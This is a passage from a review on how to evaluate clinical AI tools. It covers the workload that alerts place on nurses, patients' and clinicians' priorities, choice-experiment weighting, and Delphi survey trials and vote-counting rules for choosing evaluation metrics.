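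The evidence from Duke describes the burden in detail but doesn't measure it. During the project, Elish, an independently funded anthropologist, interviewed 27 clinicians, technologists and administrators and observed clinical work for more than 30 hours. Her study shows what kinds of work the system created in one hospital, but not how many hours that work took or whether other hospitals would have the same experience. She also co-wrote the paper by the system's builders, so the two accounts are not fully independent, although her study doesn't promote the software.

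Sendak and colleagues report that front-line doctors proposed the Duke project in 2016, but that the project team included nurses. It still took an outside observer to describe some of the nurses' work, which suggests that including nurses on the design team doesn't reveal every burden. Some burdens may be impossible to predict because they depend on how particular doctors react to particular calls. A hospital could investigate this by asking nurses before the launch what extra work they expect, then comparing their answers with what an observer records a few months later. Any extra work that appeared in both would be direct evidence that early consultation can find a missing measure.

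### Measuring the load that alerts create

Researchers have measured the number of false alerts much more often than the work each one causes. For Epic's sepsis model, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when counting per stay, and 24 when counting hour by hour. If staff spend ten minutes on each alert, finding one true case takes 70 minutes of work on the first count and more than four hours on the second. The hourly figure probably overstates the real load, since staff wouldn't repeat a full check every hour for the same patient, but measuring by how much would require a record of what they do.

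Systems also differ in how they deliver alerts. CHARTwatch rings a phone, CONCERN changes a score on a screen, and at Duke one nurse receives the alerts and passes them along so that the emergency doctors don't have to deal with them directly. Counting only the alerts that reach doctors would make Duke's design seem to place almost no burden on staff. Counting interruptions for each staff member would give a fairer comparison, especially if the count also recorded when they happened.

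An alert labelled false can still be useful. In one trial of continuous monitoring on hospital wards, 60 of 73 alarms counted as useful. There were 49 interventions where staff could see the alarms, compared with 30 where the alarms were hidden. Under the labels used for most warning scores, many useful alarms would count as false because the patient neither died nor went to intensive care. Evaluators could ask the nurse who responded whether the alert was worth having. This would take little extra work, though nurses may overrate a system they like.

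How staff use a tool can also show what they think of it. Yin and colleagues describe a trial in which only some beds had an AI display of patients' risk. Clinicians tended to move the patients they thought were sickest into those beds. This made it hard to compare the two groups' outcomes, and the reviewers rightly judged the trial to be at high risk of bias. But the clinicians' choice also suggests that they found the display worth having, which the death rates could not have shown.

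Alerts also affect patients, because extra checks can wake them at night and frequent visits from worried-looking staff may convince them that they are sicker than they are. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* says that, according to published evidence and clinicians' experience, the current version of the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals across England use, produces many false positives. Some patients would accept a few bad nights for a better chance that someone notices a problem, and others would not, so an evaluation should at least record how often alerts disturb patients' sleep.

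Yin and colleagues recommend that future trials measure several aspects of the response to alerts alongside deaths and illness:

- how many alerts staff receive and how many they acknowledge
- how long it takes for someone to assess the patient at the bedside
- staff workload
- why staff don't respond to some alerts
- how often an alert changes a diagnosis or treatment

Their own review could not compare systems on most of these. It analysed deaths, transfers, cardiac arrests, length of stay and time to treatment. *Beyond the algorithm* (Adapa, Kotte and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on cancer nursing, likewise reports a lack of evidence on how AI affects nurses' workload, judgement and autonomy. It also cites a review of 86 randomised trials of medical AI, in which nearly half the systems failed to improve patients' outcomes despite good technical performance. Workload is one possible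 reason, since an accurate alert can't help a patient if nobody has time to act on it, but the commentary doesn't test this explanation.

### Nurses who use many tools in one shift

Evaluations usually examine one tool at a time, while a nurse may use several in one shift. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, looks at the whole shift. Wells and Park listed AI tools using focus groups with nurses, industry sources and news sources, then refined the list with workshop feedback. They then studied three tools in more depth: one that schedules nurses, one that monitors patients and one that helps with charting.

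The report opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose night is a composite of real nurses' experiences. She had asked not to work the shift but couldn't find anyone able to override the scheduling system. A remote nurse interrupts her with an alert about another patient. Later she checks AI-written summaries for mistakes, and a patient throws a shoe at the screen when he can't make an AI discharge nurse understand him. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

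If each of eight tools added five minutes of work to a nurse's shift, none would look like a problem in its own evaluation, but together they would take 40 minutes. To measure the total, evaluators would need to follow nurses through whole shifts, ideally before and after a hospital adds a tool. They would also need to count time saved as well as time lost, since an AI charting tool might save half an hour of typing and then require ten minutes of corrections.

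Wells and Park also report that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They conclude that technical benchmarks are too narrow a basis for judging AI in healthcare. AI Now is an advocate as well as a research institute and openly criticises the power of AI companies, so it has a reason to emphasise harm. Focus groups are good for finding problems that nobody has thought to measure, but they can't show how common those problems are. Nurses with strong complaints may also be keener to take part.

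Wells and Park's definition of AI excludes long-standing scores that add up points by fixed rules, so their inventory also can't show whether AI tools burden nurses more than the older scores did. Duke's experience with the National Early Warning Score is a reason to include both kinds of score. If a hospital replaced a points-based score that alerted nurses often with an AI score that alerted them less, their workload could fall.

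Brad Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, has similar worries. In Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he says that companies sometimes build clinical tools without nurses, and that these tools can add to nurses' work without solving a problem they have. He represents nurses, so he too has an interest in having them consulted. He is more hopeful about some tools, though, and sees promise in sepsis models that detect a heart rate rising over six hours, from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125, and combine it with a nurse's notes and the patient's history.

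Goettl adds that hospitals need to think about which nurses they ask. A nurse who specialises in computer systems can explain how an alert travels through the electronic record, but the hospital needs to ask a triage nurse what happens when the alert goes off when someone is halfway through assessing a new patient.

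## Surveys, interviews and choice experiments on what each group wants measured

Patients, nurses and doctors mostly agree that medical AI should be accurate and that a clinician should stay in charge. They differ more on other criteria. For example, patients often ask to be told when AI is involved in their care, while nurses ask whether a tool fits into their work. Interviews and workshops are good for finding such criteria. They can't show how much accuracy someone would give up to have a person check the AI's output, but choice experiments can estimate this.

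### What patients and families ask for

Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, held a two-hour session with 17 American patients and relatives. Small groups discussed five uses of AI, and everyone rated their comfort with each use from 1 to 5. The averages were:

- 4.24 for a tool that listens to an appointment and writes the notes
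- 4.00 for software that looks for problems a radiologist missed on a scan
- 3.94 for a system that prompts a doctor to offer an HIV test
- 3.68 for a chatbot that reviews a patient's records and comments on them
- 1.68 for an AI-generated human that tells a patient they have diabetes, with no doctor present

The first four scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but people clearly disliked the last idea. That scenario combined an artificial face, bad news and an absent doctor, so we can't tell from the score which of these was the problem. Participants were open to using the same virtual human for follow-up questions, which suggests that the face alone wasn't the main objection.

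The participants' comments are more useful for choosing metrics. They wanted to know the tool's error rates, whether its training data included people like them, and whether it followed current standards of care. They also wanted to be told about the AI before it was used and to have a doctor check its work. They brought up privacy for all five uses. The session was closer to consultation than to co-design, the term Foresman and colleagues use, because the researchers had chosen the five uses and no hospital had promised to act on the answers. Eleven of the 17 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate.

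Some hospitals now record the resuscitation of children so that AI can document the treatment and assess the team. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a position paper based on earlier research, reports that live video reassures some parents but may leave others anxious or traumatised again. Staff generally accept recording but worry about being judged later for decisions they made in seconds. De Masi and colleagues propose measuring staff stress, how closely staff feel watched, parents' distress and changes in how the team communicates, and say that no standard framework for evaluating these systems includes emotional impact.

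Feeling watched can also distort the data. In one study, clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not. An AI trained on recordings may therefore learn how staff behave in front of a camera.

*Creating a Parent-Informed Pediatric Emergency Department Wait Time App* reports interviews with parents for an app that uses AI to predict waiting times. Parents described feeling forgotten, not understanding what was happening and seeing no sign of progress. They would want to know what happens next as well as how long the wait will be, but a developer might measure only how many minutes the predictions were off.

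### What nurses and doctors ask for

*Nurses’ Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice*, a review of 20 studies, found that ease of use, fit with workflow and organisational support affected whether nurses experienced AI as a benefit or a burden. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, intensive care nurses saw potential for AI in alerts and documentation but said that empathy, human oversight and professional judgement must remain central.

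Clinicians can also overlook a criterion. In the interviews in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, data scientists raised the problem of biased algorithms, but clinicians did not. One nurse stressed the need to treat every patient as unique, a related concern that wouldn't lead anyone to compare error rates between groups. The patients in the American session asked about bias, so a mixed panel would have been more likely to include bias as a criterion.

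Doctors' priorities vary with their work. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies that used choice experiments. In these studies, 66 American radiologists cared most about accuracy, while 114 German physicians cared most about saving time. *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviews 35 mental health studies, of which 20 included psychiatrists and nine included nurses. Clinicians in these studies were concerned about AI's effect on their relationships with patients and wanted to know who would be accountable for mistakes.

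Lewandowska, Street and colleagues surveyed 82 Australian staff, only nine of them doctors, for *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning* (2024). The staff preferred systems that saved time, gave reasons for their output and worked with existing software. They showed no clear support for mentioning AI when asking patients for consent, but the American patients wanted to know about it in advance, so a panel without patients could easily leave disclosure off its list.

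### The criteria side by side

De Masi and colleagues propose the measures of stress and distress in this table. The other metrics are suggestions, and the last column is an estimate based on the reviews discussed so far.

| Criterion | Who raised it | Possible metric | Commonly measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Patients, the public, doctors, radiation therapy staff | Sensitivity and share of correct alerts, compared with clinicians | Yes |
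| Works equally well for different people | Patients, the public | Error rates by group, including language and disability | Partly, mostly by sex and race |
| A clinician checks the output | Patients, nurses, mental health clinicians | Share of AI errors that staff catch before acting | Rarely |
| Patients know about the AI | Patients | Share who knew before it was used | Rarely |
| Control over personal data | Patients, mental health clinicians | Share of data uses that patients had agreed to | Rarely |
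| Saves time | Nurses, doctors, radiation therapy staff | Minutes saved or added per shift, including corrections | Rarely |
| Fits existing work | Nurses, radiation therapy staff | Extra logins and repeated data entry per task | Rarely |
| Gives understandable reasons | Patients, radiation therapy staff | Share of users who can spot a wrong recommendation from its reasons | Rarely |
| Protects the relationship with staff | Patients, nurses, mental health clinicians | Patients' own ratings after real appointments | Rarely |
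| Doesn't add to distress | Parents and emergency staff | Staff stress, feeling watched, parents' distress | Rarely |
| Families know what happens next | Parents | Share who can name the next step | Rarely |

The gaps exist partly because researchers study some groups' work more than others'. Adapa and colleagues note that evaluations in cancer care focus on tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, and far less on symptom management, patient education and coordinating care, which are central to nursing.

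The table shows who raised each criterion but not how much it matters to them. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, conclude from the literature that patients tend to focus on trust, compassion and equity. But in the choice experiments reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications, and it ranked first among patients and the public as well as clinicians. The difference may arise because people in interviews talk more about what they fear losing and take accuracy for granted.

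### How a choice experiment produces weights

A choice experiment has four steps:

1. Describe each system by a few features, such as accuracy and waiting time.
2. Offer people pairs of made-up systems and ask which they prefer, varying the features from pair to pair.
3. Fit a model that gives each feature a weight, choosing the weights that best explain people's choices.
4. Divide one weight by another to find how much of one feature people would trade for another.

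In the simplest model, a system's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The chance that someone chooses system A over system B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

As an invented example, suppose that a hospital asks its nurses to choose between alert systems with different numbers of correct and false alerts per 1,000 patients. Some systems also give a reason for each alert. The fitted weights are 0.10 for each correct alert, −0.01 for each false alert and 0.30 for giving reasons. The hospital can use them to score the two alert rules compared earlier, neither of which gives reasons:

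| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 × 0.10 = 4.0 | 30 × 0.10 = 3.0 |
| False alerts | 160 × −0.01 = −1.6 | 40 × −0.01 = −0.4 |
| Score | 2.4 | **2.6** |

The model predicts that 55% of nurses would choose rule B. Dividing 0.10 by 0.01 gives 10, so nurses would accept up to 10 more false alerts for one more correct alert. This corresponds to a threshold probability of 1/11, or about 9%, which the hospital could use to calculate net benefit.

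Giving reasons makes up for 30 false alerts (0.30 ÷ 0.01). If rule A gave reasons and rule B did not, rule A's score would rise to 2.7 and overtake rule B's. Net benefit would not reflect this because it includes only correct and false alerts.

The ratios between weights matter more than the weights themselves, because people who answer less consistently have smaller weights for every feature. A hospital that compared nurses' raw weights with patients' could therefore conclude that one group cared less about the features when its members had only hurried their answers.

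None of the seven studies of health professionals in the review by Zhang and colleagues focused on nurses, so an experiment like the invented one would fill a gap.

### A real experiment on breast screening

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians aged 40 to 74, all but one of them women. Two specialists normally read each mammogram in Australia. Each respondent answered ten questions, choosing between two hypothetical screening programmes each time. The programmes differed in the AI's role, accuracy and owner, whose data it was trained on, how the programme used women's data, and how long results took. Screening is free in Australia, so the researchers used waiting time instead of price.

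| Change to the programme | Weight | Equivalent wait |
|---|---|---|
| Results take one day longer | −0.030 | 1 day |
| AI replaces one of the two specialists | −0.300 | 10 days |
| Specialists read only the scans that AI doesn't rate as very low risk | −0.628 | 21 days |
| AI reads every scan alone | −1.153 | 39 days |
| An international company owns the AI for profit, instead of the government | −0.840 | 28 days |
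| The AI's data represent half of women, instead of all | −0.231 | 8 days |
| The AI outperforms another 5% of radiologists | +0.110 | 4 days |

The baseline for the first three AI roles in the table is a programme in which two specialists see the AI's results. Dividing 0.300 by 0.030 gives 10, so people would accept AI in place of one specialist if results came 10 days sooner. For accuracy, the paper's text gives a week, but the published weights imply just under four days.

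Results currently take two weeks, so the larger figures, 21 and 39 days sooner, cannot be literal waiting times. Better accuracy would not have made up for using AI to decide which scans specialists read either. Moving from an AI that outperforms 75% of radiologists to one that outperforms all of them adds 0.55 to the score, which outweighs the loss of one specialist but not this use of AI.

Performance can matter more to people than a human check. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, and 32 points more likely if the AI outperformed specialists. The two surveys described different kinds of care and levels of performance, so a hospital shouldn't assume that weights from one apply to the other.

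Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to predict attendance among the 531 people who had been screened before. Replacing one specialist with AI reduced predicted attendance by 5.3%. Although this prediction is based on stated choices, it suggests that a screening programme should track how many women attend as well as how many cancers the AI finds.

Lewandowska and colleagues measured the radiation therapy staff's preferences in minutes of planning time saved per patient instead of days. Staff would accept a system less accurate than manual work only if it saved at least 111 minutes, although the largest saving in the survey was 60. They valued basic reasons for the AI's output as much as saving 59 minutes and detailed reasons as much as saving 56, so giving this group more detail would gain a developer little.

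### Ranking and rating

Asking people to rank or rate criteria directly is simpler. *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, an online survey in Wales, asked the public and health professionals to rank ethical principles. Both groups put beneficence (doing good) first and environmental impact last. Because both groups ranked similar lists, this is better evidence of agreement than a comparison of separate studies. But people can easily agree on a word like "beneficence", and a ranking doesn't show whether the first item matters slightly more than the second or ten times more.

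Ratings often separate items even less. In *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation of Generative AI–Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, nine people rated seven considerations, and nobody called any of them slightly important or unimportant. Ratings like these would give a team little help in choosing just three metrics. Delphi surveys that rely on ratings have the same problem.

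Researchers can also ask people directly which of two qualities matters more when they conflict. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* did this with groups of 21 to 24 clinicians, who tended to put explainability ahead of trust. This result doesn't show how much trust they would give up for more explainability.

Direct methods can cover dozens of criteria and work with a small group, while the choice experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used between three and eight features. Pearce and colleagues estimated that their choice experiment needed 500 people for reliable results, more than most hospitals could recruit from their own nurses. A sensible order is to collect criteria in interviews, shorten the list by ranking, and then use a choice experiment only for the few trade-offs that would change which system scores best.

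### Untried systems, chosen features and hidden minorities

People in choice experiments usually judge systems they have never used. All the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used hypothetical choices, and none compared those choices with what people later did. Only 21% of the Australian respondents knew how specialists currently read mammograms, and about a quarter changed their answer when asked the same question twice. A nurse who accepts ten false alerts on a questionnaire may feel differently at the end of a night shift.

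The remedy is to give people some experience before asking them, then ask again later. In *Exploring patient perspectives on how they can and should be engaged*, Adus, Macklin and Pinto (2023) gave 30 patients a half-hour lesson on AI before their focus groups. For an alert system, nurses could work a simulated shift with each alert threshold, answer the survey, and answer it again after a month of real use. Researchers should also compare what people say they would choose with what they do, such as whether women who said they would skip AI screening did skip it.

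Researchers also choose which features respondents are asked about. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, asked 533 members of the public about accuracy, autonomy, cost, delays and data privacy. Their earlier survey of staff had asked about explanations and software compatibility but not cost or privacy. The two surveys therefore can't show whether patients care less than staff about explanations. Some staff pointed out that the staff survey left out the price of the system and its effect on their skills.

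The range offered for each feature affects the results as much as the choice of features does. Data use had no clear effect on choices in the Australian breast screening survey, although privacy worried the American patients. But the Australian options covered only direct care or uses of non-identifiable data, and none involved a leak or a sale. Ranges also affect measures of "relative importance", which multiply each feature's weight by the range on offer and divide by the total for all features. Accuracy accounts for about 17% of importance in the Australian results. If the range of accuracy had been twice as wide and the weight the same, the figure would have been about 30%.

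This may be one reason the Singapore survey in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* produced such different results. Among its 596 respondents, responsibility accounted for 31.5% of importance and explainability for 27.7%, ahead of the quality of the AI's decisions. Local values may also explain some of the difference.

Patients and nurses should therefore help list the features and set their ranges, and both groups should answer a shared core of questions. The patients Adus and colleagues interviewed wanted to be involved as early as the choice of problem. Pearce and colleagues had two consumer representatives as co-authors and first tested their survey with eight people. Researchers can also publish the features they dropped and end the survey with an open question about what was missing.

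The average penalty of 39 days for AI reading scans alone hides a large disagreement between two groups of respondents, and a programme designed around it would suit neither. For the 40% of respondents who cared most about accuracy, the weights imply a penalty of about two days, which could be due to chance. For the 42% who were most averse to AI, they imply about 106 days.

The remaining 18% cared much more than others about whose data the AI had learned from. Their weights valued representing all women rather than half at about 35 days, compared with 8 days overall. But the same model implies that they preferred less accurate AI, which is hard to believe, so the exact figures for this group are unreliable. In Wales, people sceptical of AI ranked autonomy first and beneficence sixth, which the overall ranking did not show.

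Researchers should report each pattern of preferences separately and recruit enough people from small groups to estimate their weights. A hospital can also set a minimum standard for some criteria, so that a gain for most patients can't make up for a dangerous error rate in a minority.

Reporting results by group still leaves out people who never answered. *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology* reports difficulty recruiting fathers and parents with less education. Patients in the study by Adus and colleagues suggested paying people for their time and travel, recruiting in several languages, and holding sessions in libraries. One added that people who work all day may be free only in the evening or at the weekend.

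## Randomised trials of Delphi surveys, and the rules for combining votes

A hospital that has asked doctors, nurses and patients what they want measured still has to combine their answers into one list. Medical researchers often do this with a Delphi survey, which people answer anonymously in several rounds. Randomised trials suggest that what people see between rounds has some effect on the final list. The rule for counting the votes can change the list much more.

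### How a Delphi survey works

Most of these trials took place inside projects to agree a core outcome set, the minimum list of outcomes that every trial in a given condition should measure. A typical survey has six steps:

1. Researchers list possible outcomes from published studies and interviews with patients.
2. Patients and professionals rate every outcome on their own, usually from 1 to 9, with 7 to 9 meaning critical.
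3. The researchers summarise the scores and send everyone the questionnaire again, with the summary next to the person's own earlier score.
4. People rate the outcomes again, and can keep or change their scores. Some surveys have a third round.
5. The researchers apply a retention rule, such as "keep an outcome if at least 70% of people rate it 7 to 9".
6. A smaller group usually meets to settle the final list.

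Choosing outcomes for clinical trials is much like choosing evaluation criteria for AI. In both cases, people of unequal status pick a few measures from a long list, and no outside fact can prove their choice right. The randomised trials of Delphi surveys are therefore the closest experimental evidence, although none of those described here involved AI. The comparison is weakest for technical items. Patients rating outcomes of surgery know what pain is like, but few have thought about false alert rates, so they might rely more on professionals' opinions when the subject is AI.

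The main attraction of a Delphi survey is anonymity. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, point out that participants don't interact directly, so nobody feels pressure to be seen agreeing with a senior or domineering colleague. This should help a nurse who would only hint at an opinion in front of a consultant. Anonymity doesn't limit the power of whoever writes the list of outcomes, however. Sinha and colleagues recommend first asking participants to propose outcomes themselves, but most of the 15 surveys they reviewed did not do this.

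### Three trials of what people see between rounds

*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) reports trials run inside three Delphi surveys. Two were about which outcomes to measure, one after bowel cancer surgery and the other after breast reconstruction. The third was about what to tell patients before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus (the gullet). After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned people to see either their own group's scores or the scores of patients and professionals side by side. About 420 patients and 254 professionals completed the second round.

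A group kept an item if at least 70% of its members rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3. Patients and professionals agreed on an item if both groups kept it or both dropped it.

| Survey | Scores people saw | Both kept | Only patients kept | Only professionals kept | Both dropped | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | Own group | 10 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 65% |
| Bowel cancer | Both groups | 10 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 74% |
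| Breast reconstruction | Own group | 16 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 82% |
| Breast reconstruction | Both groups | 17 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | Own group | 11 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 65% |
| Oesophageal cancer | Both groups | 14 | 4 | 7 | 26 | 78% |

Agreement between patients and professionals was 65–82% among people who saw only their own group's scores and 74–94% among those who saw both groups' scores. In the bowel cancer survey, the whole gain came from items that both groups dropped, which rose from 20 to 24. The number both kept was 10 either way. In the breast survey, both groups kept one more item in common and dropped three more.

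The oesophageal figures cannot be compared fairly because the two arms rated different lists. The 65% is based on 29 items that both groups had supported in the first round, while the 78% is based on those 29 plus another 22 that only one group had supported.

In all three surveys, two fewer items had support only from patients when people saw both groups' scores. Such items are a large part of the reason for asking patients. Professionals may have come to support some of them, at least in the breast and oesophageal surveys, but higher agreement isn't necessarily better for patients.

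People who saw both groups' scores didn't change their ratings more often than the others. In most groups, participants changed about half of their ratings, whichever scores they had seen. Brookes and colleagues infer that the extra scores affected the direction of the changes.

### Who moved towards whom

The agreement figures can't show whether patients moved towards professionals or the reverse. A better clue is how many items survived within a group under one kind of feedback but not the other:

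| Survey | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 10 of 46 items | 2 of 46 items |
| Breast reconstruction | 1 of 34 | 3 of 34 |
| Oesophageal cancer | 2 of 44 | 7 of 36 |

The feedback affected patients' choices more than professionals' in the bowel cancer survey, but affected professionals' choices more in the other two. In the oesophageal survey, professionals kept 16 of 36 items after seeing only their own scores, and 21 of the same 36 after seeing patients' scores too. In an early report of that trial, *Core outcome set development*, Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013) noticed a trend for patients' scores to influence professionals. The trials therefore don't support the idea that patients always give way to professionals.

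The most worrying item was "passing blood" in the bowel cancer survey. In the first round, patients gave it an average of 7 and professionals 5. In the second round, 79% of patients who had seen only patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' scores. With a cut-off of 70%, only the first of these groups kept the item. Brookes and colleagues suggest that patients may have lowered their scores to match the professionals'.

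Other items do not fit this pattern. Professionals gave "lymph node harvest", the number of lymph nodes a surgeon removes for testing, a higher average score than patients did (8 against 7). If patients were deferring to professionals, those who saw the professionals' scores should have raised their own, but 56% of them rated the item essential, compared with 74% of patients who had not seen those scores.

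This also makes the result for passing blood less convincing. The two arms had only 42 and 44 patients. Before anyone saw feedback, the arms in the three surveys already differed by at least 10 percentage points on 9–29% of items, most often where groups were small. With 46 items compared, a single gap of 24 points could be partly due to chance.

Most of the professionals were consultant surgeons, who made up 67–92% of the professionals in each arm. Specialist nurses made up 5–24%, with 43 nurses across the three surveys. Patients who saw the professionals' scores, and nurses who saw only their "own group" scores, were mainly seeing surgeons' scores. So the trials can't show whether nurses deferred to surgeons, or whether patients would have responded differently to nurses' scores. A survey about AI metrics should show nurses' scores separately from doctors'.

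### Other trials of the method

One group can also influence another when no patients are involved. *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings* (Campbell, 1999) reports a trial in which British family doctors and health care managers rated 240 possible indicators of the quality of primary care. Half of each profession then saw only their own profession's scores, and the other half saw the whole sample's scores. Managers rated the indicators higher overall, but people who saw the whole sample's scores changed their ratings under the other profession's influence.

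A trial from 2018 found no clear effect. MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, asked patients and professionals to rate 79 outcomes for prostate cancer. They compared three kinds of feedback:

- own group only, which ended with 92% agreement
- both groups shown separately, which ended with 90%
- both groups combined into one set of scores, which ended with 87% (the paper's abstract gives 84%, which was this arm's figure in the first round)

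Agreement was already 91%, 90% and 84% before any feedback, so there was little left to change. Each arm also had only about 16 professionals. The result is compatible with the trials by Brookes and colleagues, where the effect on individual items was larger in the two surveys that began with more disagreement. Showing the groups' scores separately takes almost no extra work, and a combined score would hide disagreement from the people meant to consider it, so separate scores are a sensible default where people disagree.

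Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, tested a faster design. They randomly assigned 222 parents, healthcare providers and researchers to one of two surveys about treatments for newborns with disturbed brain function. One survey had three rounds. The other was a "real-time" survey, in which people saw each group's scores as soon as they had rated an outcome and could change their own score immediately or later.

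More people finished the real-time survey (83%) than the three-round version (54%). The results differed for 25 of 92 outcomes, although no outcome was kept in one survey and rejected outright in the other. The three-round survey kept 50 outcomes and the real-time one kept 65, so neither list was short enough to use.

In the real-time design, early participants also influence what later participants see. Quirke and colleagues first collected scores from 17 people so that later participants would have scores to look at. Most people then kept their original scores, but among those who changed them, later recruits moved closer to the final average than early recruits did. A hospital using this design to choose AI metrics should make sure nurses and patients are well represented among the first to answer.

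### The same votes under five rules

After the last round, someone has to count. Suppose 60 doctors, 25 nurses and 15 patients rate possible metrics for an alert system, and the cut-off is 70%. Item 1 is how often alerts cause needless checks, and item 2 is how well the model ranks patients by risk. These invented figures show how many people rate each one critical:

| | Doctors (60) | Nurses (25) | Patients (15) | Total (100) |
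|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 33 (55%) | 20 (80%) | 14 (93%) | 67 |
| Item 2 | 54 (90%) | 10 (40%) | 6 (40%) | 70 |

The list then depends on the retention rule:

| Rule | Item 1: needless checks | Item 2: ranking by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: 70% of all participants | 67%, dropped | 70%, **kept** |
| Equal group weight: the three groups' percentages average 70% | 76%, **kept** | 57%, dropped |
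| Every group must reach 70% | Dropped, because doctors are at 55% | Dropped, because nurses and patients are at 40% |
| Any one group reaching 70% is enough | **Kept** | **Kept** |
| Patients and at least one other group must reach 70% | **Kept** | Dropped |

The pooled rule counts every vote equally, so the largest group has the most influence. An item needs support from at least 30 of the 60 doctors to be kept, but doesn't need support from any patients. The panel's make-up usually depends on who replied to the invitation. The doctors' greater influence would be reasonable if the make-up instead reflected a decision about how much say each profession should have.

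When each group has equal weight, one patient's vote counts as much as four doctors' votes. This protects a small group but lets a few votes change the result. If three of the 14 patients who supported item 1 changed their minds, its average would fall to 69% and the item would be dropped.

If every group must agree on an item, five patients, eight nurses or 19 doctors could block it. The items most at risk are measures of burdens that only one group experiences, such as needless checks. Letting any one group keep an item avoids this problem and produces a longer list. This rule suits an early round, when leaving out a good idea is worse than keeping a weak one.

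Many real rules also drop an item if at least 15% of people rate it 1 to 3. In the pooled version, the 15 patients could block an item this way only if all of them rated it that low, and this condition could never help them add one.

### Rules in real surveys

Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, applied nine published rules to the final scores from two real surveys. One was about gastroschisis, in which a baby is born with the bowel outside the body, and the other about newborn care in general. The rules kept anywhere from 5 to 44 outcomes. These are six of the nine:

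| Rule | Gastroschisis (87 outcomes) | Newborn care (114 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of all participants score it above 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Over 70% of every group score it 7–9, and under 15% score it 1–3 | 18 | 15 |
| The same, or 90% of any one group score it 7–9 | 27 | 20 |
| Over 70% of all participants score it 7–9, and under 15% score it 1–3 | 27 | 24 |
| Over 60% of three groups out of four, including patients, score it 7–9 | 33 | 29 |
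| Over 80% of all participants score it 6–9 | 39 | 44 |

Any outcome that passes in every group also passes when the groups are pooled. The table therefore shows that nine outcomes in each survey passed the pooled 70% rule even though at least one group did not support them enough. Also accepting outcomes with 90% support in a single group added nine outcomes in one survey and five in the other.

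Webbe and colleagues also compared ways of summarising scores and found that the mean, the median and the percentage of scores above a threshold ranked outcomes in almost the same order, so a team with limited time should focus on the retention rule first.

They then checked which rule best predicted the final core outcome sets. No rule was best in both surveys. Even if one had been, this would have proved little, because each final set was itself the product of one of these rules and a meeting.

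Patients are usually outnumbered in these surveys. Barrington, Young and Williamson (2021), in *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets*, reviewed 78 core outcome sets and found a median of 2.7 professionals for each patient. At that ratio professionals hold 73% of the votes, so they could meet a 70% threshold in a pooled vote even if no patient agreed. The IMPACT panel for AI in intensive care, which included three nurses, also pooled its votes.

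Projects have chosen very different rules:

- *Which outcomes should always be measured in intervention studies*, about helping people with health problems to work, required 80% of all participants. Its steering group could still bring back outcomes on which the groups strongly disagreed.
- *The CORE-KDT study*, a protocol on diet therapy for childhood epilepsy, requires more than 70% of every group.
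- Quirke and colleagues kept an outcome if it had 70% support overall, with few low scores, or more than 70% support among parents alone.

If patients took the place of parents, the rule used by Quirke and colleagues would keep both items in the invented example, item 1 because of the patients' votes and item 2 because of the number of doctors who voted for it. The rule lets patients add measures but not remove those chosen by others, which seems a fair compromise for a long list but won't shorten it.

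*Development of a core outcome set for paediatric upper limb spasticity*, a 2025 protocol, says that anonymous answers will give all participants equal influence. Anonymity can stop a surgeon's reputation from swaying a parent, but it doesn't affect how many surgeons vote or how the researchers count the votes. The project puts families and clinicians in separate streams, so its organisers will have to decide how to combine the two.

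### When the rule changes halfway

A voting rule can fail in practice even if everyone accepts it. Bravington, Obita and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Core Outcome Set for the research and assessment*, studied bowel obstruction in people with advanced cancer. Their rule required each outcome to have 70% support among patients and carers and in at least two other groups. Only 10 patients and carers answered the first round, alongside 143 other people. A pooled count would have given the patients and carers less than 7% of the votes, while the chosen rule let any four of them block an outcome.

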